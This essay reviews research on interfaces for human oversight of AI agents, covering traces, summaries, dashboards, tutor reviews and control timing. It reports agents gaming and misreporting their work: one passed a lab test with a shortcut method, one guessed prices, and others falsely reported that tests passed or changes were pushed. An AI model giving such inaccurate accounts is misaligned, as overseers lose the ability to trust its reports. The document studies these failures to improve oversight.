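In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. Its final numbers fell within the permitted margin, so the laboratory's test marked them correct. When the team examined the agent's method, they found that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

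An overseer who sees only the result would approve it. Even a complete trace would help only someone who knows that the laboratory averages each fly's measurements first, and why that matters. A general list of agent failures is unlikely to include this rule, so a designer needs to learn it from the biologists.

Another task was to label each video frame by whether a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them carelessly can shift every label by one frame. The code still runs without errors, and the chart still looks reasonable.

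For his own quick check, the project's lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. The plot can expose some serious mix-ups in the data, but not a shift of one frame, because the legs would still appear to alternate. So designers can learn what to display from an expert's habits, but they shouldn't assume that those habits catch every error.

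Passi and Singh argue that overseers need to know the system, observe enough of what it does, control how it works, and have the chance to intervene in time. In the systems they observed, builders put most effort into intervention. A confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Users could read the whole log of one system they cite, but few would, because its five agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

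They also ask organisations to specify who may halt an agent, withdraw its access, demand a rerun or contest a result. The people with these powers need training and time for the work, and their employer should count it as part of the job. Otherwise, an overseer may just be the person who gets blamed.

The laboratory cases support the point about knowledge and observation better than the advice about organisations. They show that an acceptable result can hide a bad method, but not how often this happens. The team was evaluating agents, so it had good reason to inspect a run that had already passed. A biologist who just wants her results would probably stop checking once the numbers were correct.

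### What adoption can and can't show

Munzner warns that adoption, the obvious thing to measure once an interface is in use, can mislead because people may use an interface that fits their work poorly or not use one that fits it well. The developer interviews suggest how this can happen.

Some experienced developers said that standing instructions, which an agent reads before every task, directly affect the quality of its work. Yet the interviewees mostly relied on ordinary prompts. Low use doesn't necessarily mean that developers don't need standing instructions, and Dhanorkar and colleagues think that agent builders should make them more visible and easier to use.

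By contrast, developers liked test results because they were much quicker to read than code. The results' popularity is good evidence that developers need to save time, but it isn't evidence that the tests catch faults.

When an employer requires overseers to use the interface, evaluators can learn more from what overseers choose to do, such as opening an optional view, reviewing more cases than they have to, or using their old tools alongside it. If overseers rarely use a feature, evaluators still need to find out why. The feature may not help, or overseers may be unable to find it or have no time to use it.

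### Eight tutors and an AI learning assistant

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course's 159 students used an AI learning assistant to discuss their weekly exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the assistant should have behaved.

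One researcher sat in on the tutors' twelve weekly meetings without taking part. The researchers also ran one-hour workshops after weeks 6 and 12 and gave out four questionnaires. None of the researchers was on the course's teaching team, which probably made it easier for tutors to complain. They considered eight people too few for statistical tests and used the questionnaires only as supporting evidence.

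In the early meetings, the tutors seemed to see some point in improving the assistant. They mentioned the task less as the weeks went by. In the first workshop, they called it boring, tiring and tedious. One said it didn't feel like a tutor's job, because a tutor's job is to help students.

Most overseers found the workload manageable. They were more troubled by not knowing whether their feedback had any effect on the assistant. It had none until week 9, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before it changed what students saw.

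Practice didn't make the tutors feel more capable either. The questionnaires measured mastery, meaning having clear goals and knowing how well one is doing. Between weeks 5 and 9, only one tutor's rating rose, and some fell.

The tutors' complaint about the goal changed over time. In the first workshop, they said their judgements felt subjective, like giving an opinion. By the second, they had noticed that their feedback was inconsistent, and they wanted a common standard.

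In week 9, the researchers made six changes based on what they had heard. Five added features to the interface, and the sixth changed the assistant.

| Change | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choose chats to review, for example by length | Seven of the eight valued the control, though the task still felt repetitive |
| Peer sharing | Post a chat with a comment for other tutors to see | Created a sense of community |
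| Feedback inbox | Receive comments on one's own feedback | Welcome, but too infrequent |
| Save for later | Set a chat aside | Little discussed; one tutor used it to collect cases to talk over with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Send a message to the student in a chat | Helped some tutors address specific problems, but did little to connect them with students, who were anonymous and couldn't reply |
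| New instructions for the assistant | Let tutors see the effect of their feedback | Tutors wanted continuous updates and still doubted their impact |

The assistant's new instructions, based on the tutors' earlier feedback, were to keep its explanations of context short and give away less in its hints.

After the changes, mastery ratings rose for seven tutors and stayed level for the eighth. Tutors praised peer sharing in the second workshop, but all except one rated the task's relatedness, meaning connection with other people, the same as before or lower. Faas and colleagues suspect that the feature made tutors more aware of the contact they were missing. The questionnaire may also explain the result, because only two questions covered relatedness, and one was about whether the work was likely to affect other people's lives significantly, which sharing chats with colleagues wouldn't change.

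### What the new interface couldn't fix

The tutors still doubted their impact after the redesign. The researchers conclude that when overseers can't trace an intervention to its effect, this "is not an interface problem but an oversight problem". An interface can show a tutor what her feedback changed only if somebody has acted on it. The lecturer had a good reason to hold the feedback back, but as a result the tutors spent two months on work that changed nothing for students.

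The tutors also couldn't learn from the interface how the assistant ought to behave. Two sensible tutors may disagree about how much a hint should give away, and more information about the assistant won't settle it. An interface can display an agreed standard and show tutors where their judgements differ, but someone responsible for the course has to choose the standard. Until they do, each tutor will review conversations by their own standard.

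Designing the task so that overseers learn from it might make it less boring. Several tutors enjoyed the task when they learned something, for instance about their own way of helping students. But Faas and colleagues warn that if designers build on this, overseers' judgement may come to depend on the system they are supposed to assess. Closer contact with students would reduce the students' privacy, because tutors would see more of their individual conversations.

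### What months of observation add

Some participants in the grading workshops were bored or tired after 20 minutes, so even short sessions can reveal boredom. But they can't show whether it passes, or whether people gradually stop talking about the task, as the tutors did.

Workarounds also take time to emerge. Tutors were passing anonymised chats to each other through private channels before the researchers added peer sharing, but they mentioned this only in the second workshop. One tutor referred difficult decisions to the teaching assistants because the interface offered only two options. After the redesign, the same tutor used student messaging to give the assistant feedback on particular messages instead of the whole chat. Designers can learn from each workaround about a need that the official interface didn't meet, though some workarounds could create privacy problems.

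A long study can also show how people's idea of their role changes. Tutors said little about contact with other tutors until they had tried peer sharing. They then began to imagine discussing the assistant's behaviour with students as well. Designers could not have learned of this requirement by interviewing tutors before designing the interface.

Another reason to follow overseers for months comes from Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), who argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI erodes the skills and attention that oversight requires. They also describe approval fatigue, in which people rubber-stamp repeated permission requests. Their position paper draws together research on automation and AI use but reports no new experiment. If they are right, a test with fresh participants will make an interface look better than it is. The tutor study can't settle whether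 they are right, because it tracked how the tutors felt about the work and not how many of the assistant's errors they caught.

That gap matters more than the small sample. An interface that makes overseers happier may keep them attentive, but it could also just make poor oversight more pleasant. Eight people are enough to discover that private sharing happens or that nobody has set a standard, but too few to estimate how common such problems are elsewhere.

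It's also hard to say which change helped. All six took effect in the same week, and tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface before the study ended. Mastery may have risen because of the inbox, the assistant's new behaviour or the novelty. Tolerability ratings fell somewhat over the term, and the researchers point out that tutors' own courses get busier towards the end. A future study could give half the overseers the new interface a month earlier than the rest. Eight tutors would still be too few for statistical conclusions, but the staggered start would help separate the effects of the redesign from those of the time of term.

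The researchers were also judging their own work. Cedric Faas led both the grading workshops and the tutor study. The team built its features from the workshop framework and then sorted the tutors' comments into that framework's five categories, so concerns that didn't fit may have received less attention. Reassuringly, the team reported results that went against its hopes, including the relatedness ratings and the features that tutors barely discussed.

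Samir Passi co-wrote the developer interviews, the Data & Society report and the position paper, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams would be. Longer studies remain scarce, though Faas and colleagues cite *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), a year-long study of AI in radiation oncology, as an exception.

For most organisations, a reasonable plan is to observe a few overseers closely before designing the interface, then stay in touch with them for at least several months after launch. Interviews with a larger group can show whether others have the same problems. Organisations still need to test whether overseers catch faults.

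### Whose problem is the refund agent?

In the refund example, someone rewords the returns policy, after which an agent begins wrongly refusing refunds to 100 customers a day. The problem affects the customers first, because they have lost their money. It also concerns the overseer, who is there to help them, and the policy's owner, the only person who can stop the errors at their source by correcting the wording. A screen designed only for the overseer could leave the policy's owner out.

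Suppose the overseer needs three minutes to check a refusal. In an eight-hour shift with no breaks, she can check 160 of the day's 1,300 refusals. If she picks them at random, she will find about 12 of the 100 wrongful ones, leaving about 88 customers without their refunds even if she makes no mistakes. Before designing the screen, someone should watch a few shifts to see how long a check takes and whether she also has to answer customers' calls.

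She needs a way to act on the whole group of cases. The shop has given her a button that pauses the agent, but it would stop all 10,000 requests a day, and she may reasonably hesitate to press it over a suspicion about broken mugs. If she could pause only the damaged-goods requests, 400 cases a day would go to people, which is 20 hours of work at three minutes each. If she could hold only the agent's refusals in that group, people would have 120 cases to review, or six hours of work. She could just about do that alone if her manager let her other work wait.

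Designers can find out about an overseer's authority by asking when an overseer last paused the agent, who had to approve it, and what happened to that overseer afterwards. If nobody has ever paused the agent, the designers should find out whether there was never a reason to, or whether overseers expect trouble if they do.

The shop also needs to decide what it owes customers. If the new policy is vague about goods damaged in the post, one overseer may reverse a refusal that another would uphold, much as the tutors gave conflicting feedback. The policy's owner has to decide the rule and be available to overseers when a new case doesn't fit it.

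After launch, evaluators could follow the overseers for three months. They might note whether overseers check the refusal rates without a reminder, whether they keep their own lists, and how long the policy's owner takes to respond to a report. If reversals fall, the agent may have improved or the overseers may have stopped looking. If reports go unanswered for weeks, the shop should fix that before it pays for another redesign.

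## Does it show the right data for the right task?

An agent that works for an hour can leave a record of hundreds of steps, dozens of files and one short completion message. At the abstraction layer, designers decide which of these data to show an overseer and what task the data should help with. A good choice for one task can be a poor one for another, even with the same overseer and agent.

### From one output to thousands of runs

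An output is a single answer or decision, and a trace is that output plus the steps that led to it. A run is a whole piece of delegated work, including its goal, the choices the agent made and everything it produced. A body of runs is a collection of many runs.

| Data | A task it helps with | A task it makes hard |
|---|---|---|
| Single output | Checking an answer against a trusted record | Finding out whether the agent guessed |
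| Trace | Following what the agent did, in order | Seeing how often the same thing happens elsewhere |
| Run | Judging whether the agent's choices served the goal | Telling whether this run is unusual |
| Body of runs | Noticing a changed rate or a recurring weakness | Verifying any one answer |

In the refund example, suppose the overseer opens the trace for a customer whom the agent wrongly refused. The agent read the message, found the order, consulted the policy and refused. The trace of a correct refusal looks much the same, so she could read dozens of traces without suspecting anything. The refusal rates for each reason would reveal the problem, but she would still have to check individual cases to find out which of the day's 120 damaged-goods refusals to reverse.

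To compare versions, she needs matched cases. If the shop replays the same 400 damaged-goods requests under the old and new policy wording, and the decision changes on 100 of them, those 100 requests are the useful data. Two separate lists, one of the 20 refusals under the old wording and one of the 120 under the new, contain the same information, but she would have to match the requests herself.

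An overseer deciding whether to stop an agent needs to know what it is about to do, which even a complete record of finished steps doesn't show. She also needs to know whether anyone could undo that action and how much time she has.

### What a log leaves the reader to work out

Agents often present their work as one long log. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this format suits someone who wants to review a run in sequence. But comparing two findings requires moving between distant entries and remembering the details. It is even harder to recover a direction that the agent considered and dropped, because the final outputs may not mention it.

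In interviews, 12 researchers and research engineers who use agents, some for runs of more than 19 hours, all said they had trouble reconstructing what the agent had decided and why. One found by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 when it should have been 2,000. Another caught a single incorrect if-statement that had invalidated an entire experiment, but only because an expert thought the result looked suspicious. Several had built their own tables and diagrams to get the information out of the log.

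Much of a log may also be irrelevant to the task. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by web-browsing agents. Two researchers judged whether someone would need each step to trace or verify the agent's final answer. On average, 3.1 of the 12.3 steps in a run were needed. The others were mostly scrolling, loading pages, failed attempts and abandoned searches. The paper's tool, also called HANSEL, uses a language model to pick out the pages that the answer relied on, and is designed to leave out abandoned plans.

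That filter is sensible for checking an answer, but it would be bad for a researcher who wants to know which ideas the agent dropped, or an investigator who wants to know whether it tried to open files it wasn't supposed to. It also can't show anything the agent never looked at. If an agent reads only the first page of results and reports the cheapest flat there, the filter won't show a cheaper flat on the second page.

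### Twelve people with the full trace

The most detailed evidence on this layer comes from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). It reports three studies of Magentic-UI, an interface for an agent that can browse the web, run code and handle files. The interface shows the agent's plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who knew something about agents.

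In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so that they would leave the agent alone and come back to it. They could edit its plan, take over the browser or try again. Of the 31 attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical errors, 16 ended in a wrong result.

- **Adding a Hawaiian pizza to a cart:** one of nine attempts went wrong. The participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three added items and the participant believed it, but the cart contained two.
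- **Listing a recipe site's tuna appetisers:** five of ten went wrong, usually because the agent didn't scroll down to a section whose heading was already visible.
- **Working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes:** ten of 12 went wrong. In six cases, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of the three arrived at the right answer.

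The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two participants noticed, one because Magentic-UI displayed a question about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

These figures describe what person and agent achieved together, so they aren't a detection rate. Because the study tested only one interface, it can't show that the trace caused the errors, but it does show that people can miss relevant facts that are on the screen. Nine of the 12 complained that the text, screenshots or plans were too long, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts.

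### Flowchart, citation or specification

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter summaries. They asked 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, to imagine that they had given the agent a task and were returning to find it finished. The participants then had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as connected boxes. The citation summary was a short text that justified the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The specification had a checklist of requirements that a correct answer must meet, followed by a list of assumptions, such as that the family wouldn't bring guests to the museum. It didn't follow the order of events. The full trace remained available with all three.

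| Summary | Right judgement when the answer was wrong | Right judgement when the answer was correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% (9 of 23) | 92% (11 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Citation | 52% (12 of 23) | 83% (10 of 12) | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% (15 of 23) | 100% (12 of 12) | 8.7 minutes |

People did best with the specification, but it took them longest, and they went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary. They may have found more faults partly because the specification was hard to follow on its own. One participant complained that it broke up the context, and had to check most of the trace.

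The comparison is weaker than the percentages suggest. Each summary had its own three tasks, and only two of the three had wrong answers. The faults paired with the specification may have been easier to spot. The summaries also differed in both appearance and content, so a flowchart with a list of assumptions beside it might have done just as well. The researchers treat the study as exploratory, which seems right.

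On average, participants ranked the specification first and Magentic-UI's original trace last. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the original trace came first. People seem to know they need the detail, even if they dislike reading it.

### Why a sensible process can hide a bad step

Half of the participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. Often it was reasonable. For example, finding the prices, multiplying by the number of visits and subtracting is a sensible way to compare aquarium tickets with annual passes. But the agent had guessed one of the prices, and a box labelled "find the youth price" looks the same whether the agent found the price or made it up.

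A summary of the process mostly describes the plan, so it can reveal a bad plan. It is much less useful for revealing mistakes in how the agent carried out a good plan, because it leaves out the details that would show them.

The complete trace contains those details, but the overseer has to find them. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) analysed 5,851 recorded sessions of developers working with coding agents. The median session contained 59 actions. At 20 seconds per action, an overseer would need about 20 minutes to read them all. In five minutes she could read only a quarter of them, and she wouldn't know beforehand which ones contain the fault.

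When agents summarised their own work in these sessions, their closing reports referred to an average of 9.4% of their actions. This figure understates what the reports covered, because the method matched each claim to one action at most. For example, it would count "I updated the five configuration files" as covering one edit. The median report made four claims, which under this method could cover no more than 7% of 59 actions.

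The individual examples are more worrying. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files, not run them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained no push. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich can't say how common such claims are. They used a language model to check the claims against the logs, but it was far too lenient when they compared its verdicts with their own on 99 claims, so they draw no conclusions from its overall figure.

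They also found that reports resembled the agent's original plan more, and its actions less, when the agent had departed from the plan. This follows partly from how they defined the measures. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, its report can't match the plan better than it matches the log. Still, an overseer who compares only the plan with the report may be comparing two accounts of what the agent intended to do.

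Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome that no action in the log would have verified. An overseer would then see "all tests pass" next to a warning that no test had run. They haven't tried this with users, but the warning would give overseers a reason to open a specific part of the trace.

### Faster and more confident, but no better at finding errors

For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking on a requirement or an assumption opened the matching text and screenshot. The comparison interface had the same trace and screenshots without these aids.

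Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely. The researchers varied the order and which tasks went with which interface, so this comparison is much fairer than the previous one.

| Outcome | Original trace | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
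|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they missed a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

The difference in accuracy is two judgements, with 37 of 48 correct using the new interface and 35 using the original trace. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the difference arose because they rejected two correct answers with the original trace and none with the new interface.

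The confidence results are more troubling. With the original trace, participants who accepted an answer were much more confident when it was correct (5.0) than when it was wrong (3.6), so low confidence was a useful warning. With the new interface, the two averages were almost the same (4.7 and 4.8). A manager who asked for a second opinion whenever an overseer felt unsure would therefore have caught fewer of the missed errors with the new interface.

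The green ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a tick. A tick looks to an overseer like the result of a check, but it may only repeat the agent's claim. The researchers raise this possibility but didn't test it. A future study could compare these ticks with ones based on evidence from outside the trace.

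### What Hedges' g can show with 12 people

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, so evaluators can use it to compare effects on time, accuracy and confidence. It includes a small correction because small samples tend to exaggerate the difference. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

For example, participants who caught a wrong answer took 41 seconds less on average with the new interface. Dividing 41 by the standard deviation of about 62 seconds gives about 0.67. The correction reduces this to 0.65, and the minus sign means less time.

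The confidence interval shows how uncertain the result is, which g alone does not, by giving the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium loss to a large gain, so the study can't show that the interface has no effect on accuracy. By a standard calculation, researchers would need roughly 240 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.18, if each participant tries both interfaces and scores on the two are moderately correlated.

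The time saving of −0.65 is also uncertain, because it covers only the wrong answers that participants caught and its interval includes zero. That interval is probably too narrow, since the formula treats 26 judgements by at most 12 people as independent. The interval for the rise in false confidence is probably too narrow for the same reason, and it only just excludes zero.

Like the study of eight tutors, these studies are better at revealing a problem, such as a participant trusting a false log entry, than at estimating how common it is.

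A separate laboratory found the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues tested HANSEL with 14 participants. HANSEL opened an answer's source pages with the agent's filters still applied and the evidence highlighted. The comparison interface gave the answer and links to its sources, and both interfaces included the full trace. Among correct judgements, participants took 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. Their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. Accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants still failed to submit the right one about a third of the time.

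In two small studies, people who saw better-selected data became more confident but not clearly more accurate. This doesn't prove a general rule, but designers shouldn't treat users' confidence as a sign that the interface shows the right data.

### Goals, decisions and results in one run

Checking an answer is a fairly narrow task. A researcher who returns to an overnight run may have no single answer to check, and may care more about which questions the agent pursued. Suh and colleagues built Atlas, a workspace for this kind of review.

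Its main display is a tree with the research goal at the root. Branches show which directions the agent pursued, put off or ruled out, with the recorded reasons. The papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings from the run appear separately, and the user can arrange them as a list, timeline, table, graph, set of clusters or plot with two axes. Links lead from a finding to the decision behind it and from there to the goal.

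Suppose a finding depends on a strict scoring rule. In Atlas, the researcher can follow the link from the finding to the experiment and inspect how the agent scored it, whereas in a log she would have to come across the moment when the agent chose that rule.

The study compared Atlas with a chat window and file viewer that had the same transcript and files. Fourteen researchers each supplied two research questions, and an agent worked on each question for an average of 84 minutes. The researchers then spent 20 minutes reviewing one run in each interface, following six prompts.

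Participants gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 for making decisions clear, compared with 3.8 for the other interface. For making sense of the results, the medians were 6.0 and 4.0. Their workload ratings fell from 12.0 to 8.8 on a 20-point scale. They especially valued seeing the directions the agent had dropped. The plain transcript also contained these, but many participants had trouble finding them there.

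All these outcomes are participants' ratings. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown any improvement in verification accuracy or in the quality of later research. Every participant also felt more confident about what to do next, but this is less reassuring because the Magentic-UI participants became more confident about errors they had missed. Some participants considered the two interfaces equally useful for deciding whether findings contradicted each other or answered the research question.

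Six participants then used Atlas freely for about a week. One had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, then saw in the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset. This is only an anecdote, but the tree is meant to make such discoveries possible. But most of the six stayed in the chat and didn't discover the alternative arrangements by themselves. Two looked for the reasoning behind the agent's choices and didn't find enough of it.

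### Patterns across a hundred papers

In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), Pal and Mueller present a set of linked charts for overseeing systems that produce whole research papers. They applied the charts to 103 papers by FARS, a system that had run continuously for more than 417 hours.

One chart shows the distribution of review scores. Others show which weaknesses reviewers mention together, how weaknesses and research topics change over time, and how scores vary by field. The last chart plots each paper's novelty against its "impact", to help people choose which papers to read.

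The charts suggest that low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons, missing related work and insufficient statistics. Some weaknesses became less common as the system produced more papers, but complaints about narrow evaluation became more common. No one could find these patterns by reading a single paper's trace.

However, the reviews came from an AI reviewing service. If complaints about narrow evaluation increase, the papers may have changed, or the reviewer may respond differently to newer topics. An overseer would have to read some of the papers to find out which. Pal and Mueller acknowledge that errors by the system and its reviewer may compound.

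The names of the derived data could also mislead people. "Impact" is the review score and doesn't measure whether anyone used the work. "Novelty" is higher for papers whose keywords are rare among the 103, so a paper on a familiar subject could score highly if FARS had seldom written about it. An overseer could use these figures, with care, to find weak papers, but would probably need other data to find important discoveries.

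Pal and Mueller haven't tested their charts with users. Their case study shows that someone can draw the charts and notice patterns in them, but it includes no performance measurements or participant ratings.

### Whose work were people doing?

Most of the evidence so far doesn't meet Munzner's requirement that target users do their own work, because the researchers assigned the tasks.

| Study | Measured performance | Participants' ratings | Whose work |
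|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, full trace | Right and wrong results | None used here | Three assigned tasks, plus one of their own |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three summaries | Correct judgements, time | Preference | Assigned |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final interface | Correct judgements, time | Confidence | Assigned |
| Zhang and colleagues | Correct answers, time, pages visited | Confidence, effort, usefulness | Assigned |
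| Suh and colleagues, comparison | None | Clarity, workload, preference | Own research questions, assigned review prompts |
| Suh and colleagues, one week of use | None | Comments on usefulness | Own work |
| Pal and Mueller | None | None | No participants |

Studies that assign people the task of judging an answer don't show whether they would check it otherwise. The Magentic-UI researchers asked participants for a verdict on every answer, but several said they wouldn't make the same effort in everyday life. These studies also don't show whether overseers need to produce a yes-or-no verdict. Someone watching an agent spend money may care more about whether to stop it now than about whether its final answer will be right. Apart from the first Magentic-UI study, all the user studies that compared displays used finished runs, so they provide almost no evidence about that decision.

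Assigned tasks can also make people seem worse at catching errors than they are. A parent from Seattle who wants an aquarium pass might immediately spot the wrong assumption about residency, while a participant assigned an imaginary family has less reason to notice it. People also differ over what counts as correct, and some change their minds as they see results.

But assigned tasks have an important advantage because the researchers know the answers. Suh and colleagues came closer to Munzner's rule by using participants' own questions, but they then had no answer key for counting the faults that people missed. LiveRAC's field study had a similar problem.

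Researchers could combine the two approaches by seeding a failure in a run on the participant's own question. For instance, they might change a sample limit from 2,000 to 20, as in the accident that one of the interviewed researchers described. Half the participants would review the run as a log and half as a tree. The researchers would count how many in each group found the fault without being prompted to look for it, then tell all the participants about it before any of them used the results. Participants would still know they were in a study, but they would be reviewing work they understood and cared about.

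## Can people read the display and act on it?

An overseer can have the right data on her screen and still misread the chart, or read it correctly and press the wrong button. Both are problems at the encoding layer, which covers the visual display and the controls. Designers can find some of these problems by inspecting the design, but they have to watch people use it to find the rest.

### What designers can check by inspection

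Researchers have ranked ways of drawing data by how accurately people read them. As Heer, Kong and Agrawala explain in *Sizing the Horizon* (2009), position ranks first for every type of data, while hue is good for telling categories apart but poor for quantities. A designer who knows this has reason to doubt the refund screen's grid of coloured cells even before testing it, because overseers have to judge a rate from a colour.

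Expert reviewers can also check the display against heuristics, which are general rules for good displays. For instance, a colour should mean the same thing on every screen, and the screen should show whether a command has worked. In a heuristic review, several experts usually inspect the display separately, note each violation and how serious it is, and then combine their lists. On the refund screen, they might notice that after the overseer presses the button, she can't tell whether the agent has paused.

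Munzner regards such reviews as a systematic way to check that a design breaks no known guideline. They can't reveal problems that no guideline covers, and reviewers may prefer an attractive or familiar chart to one that people read better. Experts' predictions can also be wrong. Heer and colleagues expected one of the charts they tested to slow people down, but it didn't.

### Line charts and horizon graphs

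Their experiment is a good example of a clean laboratory test. It tested how far designers can shrink charts before people misread them, which matters to anyone who has to fit many charts on one screen.

A horizon graph is a line chart folded to save space. Suppose the values run from −100 to 100. The designer flips the negative values above the zero line and colours them red, which halves the height. They then cut the chart into two bands, 0 to 50 and 50 to 100, and lay the upper band over the lower one in a darker shade, which halves the height again. Four times as many charts now fit on the screen, but readers have to unstack the bands in their heads.

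In the main experiment, 30 students used ordinary line charts, flipped charts without bands, and flipped charts with two bands. Each type came in heights of 48, 24, 12 and 6 pixels. In every trial, the students saw two charts with a marked point on each, reported which point had the higher value, and estimated the difference. Each student did ten trials with each of the 12 combinations of chart type and height.

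They almost always knew which point was higher, so the estimates were more informative:

- Flipping the negative values didn't slow people down, and their estimates were at least as accurate as with an ordinary line chart twice as tall.
- Two bands added about two seconds per estimate. At heights of 12 pixels or less, though, people were as accurate with two bands as with the other charts, or more so.
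- People were about a second faster with 24-pixel charts than with 48-pixel ones, and about as accurate.

Heer and colleagues explain the errors by a chart's "virtual resolution", the height it would have if unfolded. For an ordinary line chart, this is the actual height. Flipping doubles it, and using two bands doubles it again, so a flipped two-band chart 6 pixels tall has a virtual resolution of 24. Errors stayed fairly level above about 24 pixels, but below that, each halving of the virtual resolution added about four units on the 200-unit scale.

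The test is well controlled because the researchers changed only the drawing and its height, and every student used every version. The data were artificial, so each question had a known answer. The researchers also wrote down their predictions, which made the wrong ones obvious.

But the students knew which two points to compare, whereas an overseer usually has to notice that something has changed before she can judge by how much. The best chart also depends on the comparison. *Graphical Perception of Multiple Time Series* (2010) found that separate charts generally work better for comparisons across a wide stretch of the display, while lines on shared axes tend to work better over shorter stretches.

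Flipping negative values would save no space on the refund screen, because refusal rates are never negative. On a 24-pixel chart that runs from 0% to 100%, the jump from 5% to 30% raises the line by 6 pixels. If the scale stops at 40%, the line rises by 15 pixels, but rates above 40% would run off the top. To choose between the scales, testers could show overseers 40 charts at once, with a jump in one of them, and measure how long the overseers take to find it. Some screens should contain no jump, so that testers can also count false alarms.

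### Does the control do what the overseer expects?

Testers need to measure whether the overseer can read the chart, find the right control, understand what it will do, and use it before harm occurs.

Suppose the refund screen has three controls: pause the agent, pause all damaged-goods requests, or hold only the damaged-goods refusals. The tester shows the overseer the jump in refusals and records which control she tries first and how long she takes. Before she confirms, the tester asks her what will happen to refunds the agent wants to pay, requests it is already handling, and customers it has already refused. The tester should find the correct answers by trying the control on a copy of the system instead of trusting its label. The test should also include situations that call for no action.

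In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) checked whether controls match their labels. Their dashboard, TalkTuner, displays what a chatbot's underlying model appears to assume about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The user can change these assumptions and get a new answer.

The researchers asked the model 30 questions for each of the four attributes. The model answered each question twice, with the attribute at opposite settings, and GPT-4 judged which answer came from which setting. GPT-4 was right 93% to 100% of the time, depending on the attribute, compared with about 50% for guessing.

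The controls also had effects that were not described on their labels. The chatbot had suggested direct flights to Hawaii, but when the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were none. A participant who asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives got an eight-day plan after making the same change. A control can therefore do what its label says and still surprise the person using it. Testers should compare all of the system's behaviour before and after a control is used, not just the part it is supposed to change.

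### A 90-second deadline

Two controls that look equally useful may take effect at very different times. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents a screen for watching and steering several long-running agents. Sending an agent a message interrupts its current turn, which is the work it does before it next waits for instructions, but if the user edits the task description, the agent reads the change only after the turn ends.

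For example, an agent might be deleting a shop's old order records when an alert appears because the agent has misread the cut-off date. It would start deleting records the shop needs 90 seconds after the alert, but its current turn would not end until 150 seconds after the alert.

| Step | Message | Edited task description |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer notices the alert | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Works out what is wrong | 35 seconds | 35 seconds |
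| Finds the control and writes the instruction | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Instruction takes effect | 2 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Total | 72 seconds | 150 seconds |

The overseer stops the agent with 18 seconds to spare when she has the message, but 60 seconds too late when she has the edited description, even though she works at the same speed in both cases. If the agent deletes five records a second, the shop loses 300 records in those 60 seconds.

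An average time would hide some of the failures. If 20 overseers average 72 seconds with the message, five of them might still need more than 90, so testers should report the share who act in time. They should also time each step, because moving a button can save only part of the 15 seconds, while a clearer alert might save much of the 35. The total should include any delay in the display. If the alert reaches the screen 30 seconds late, even the message takes effect after 102 seconds.

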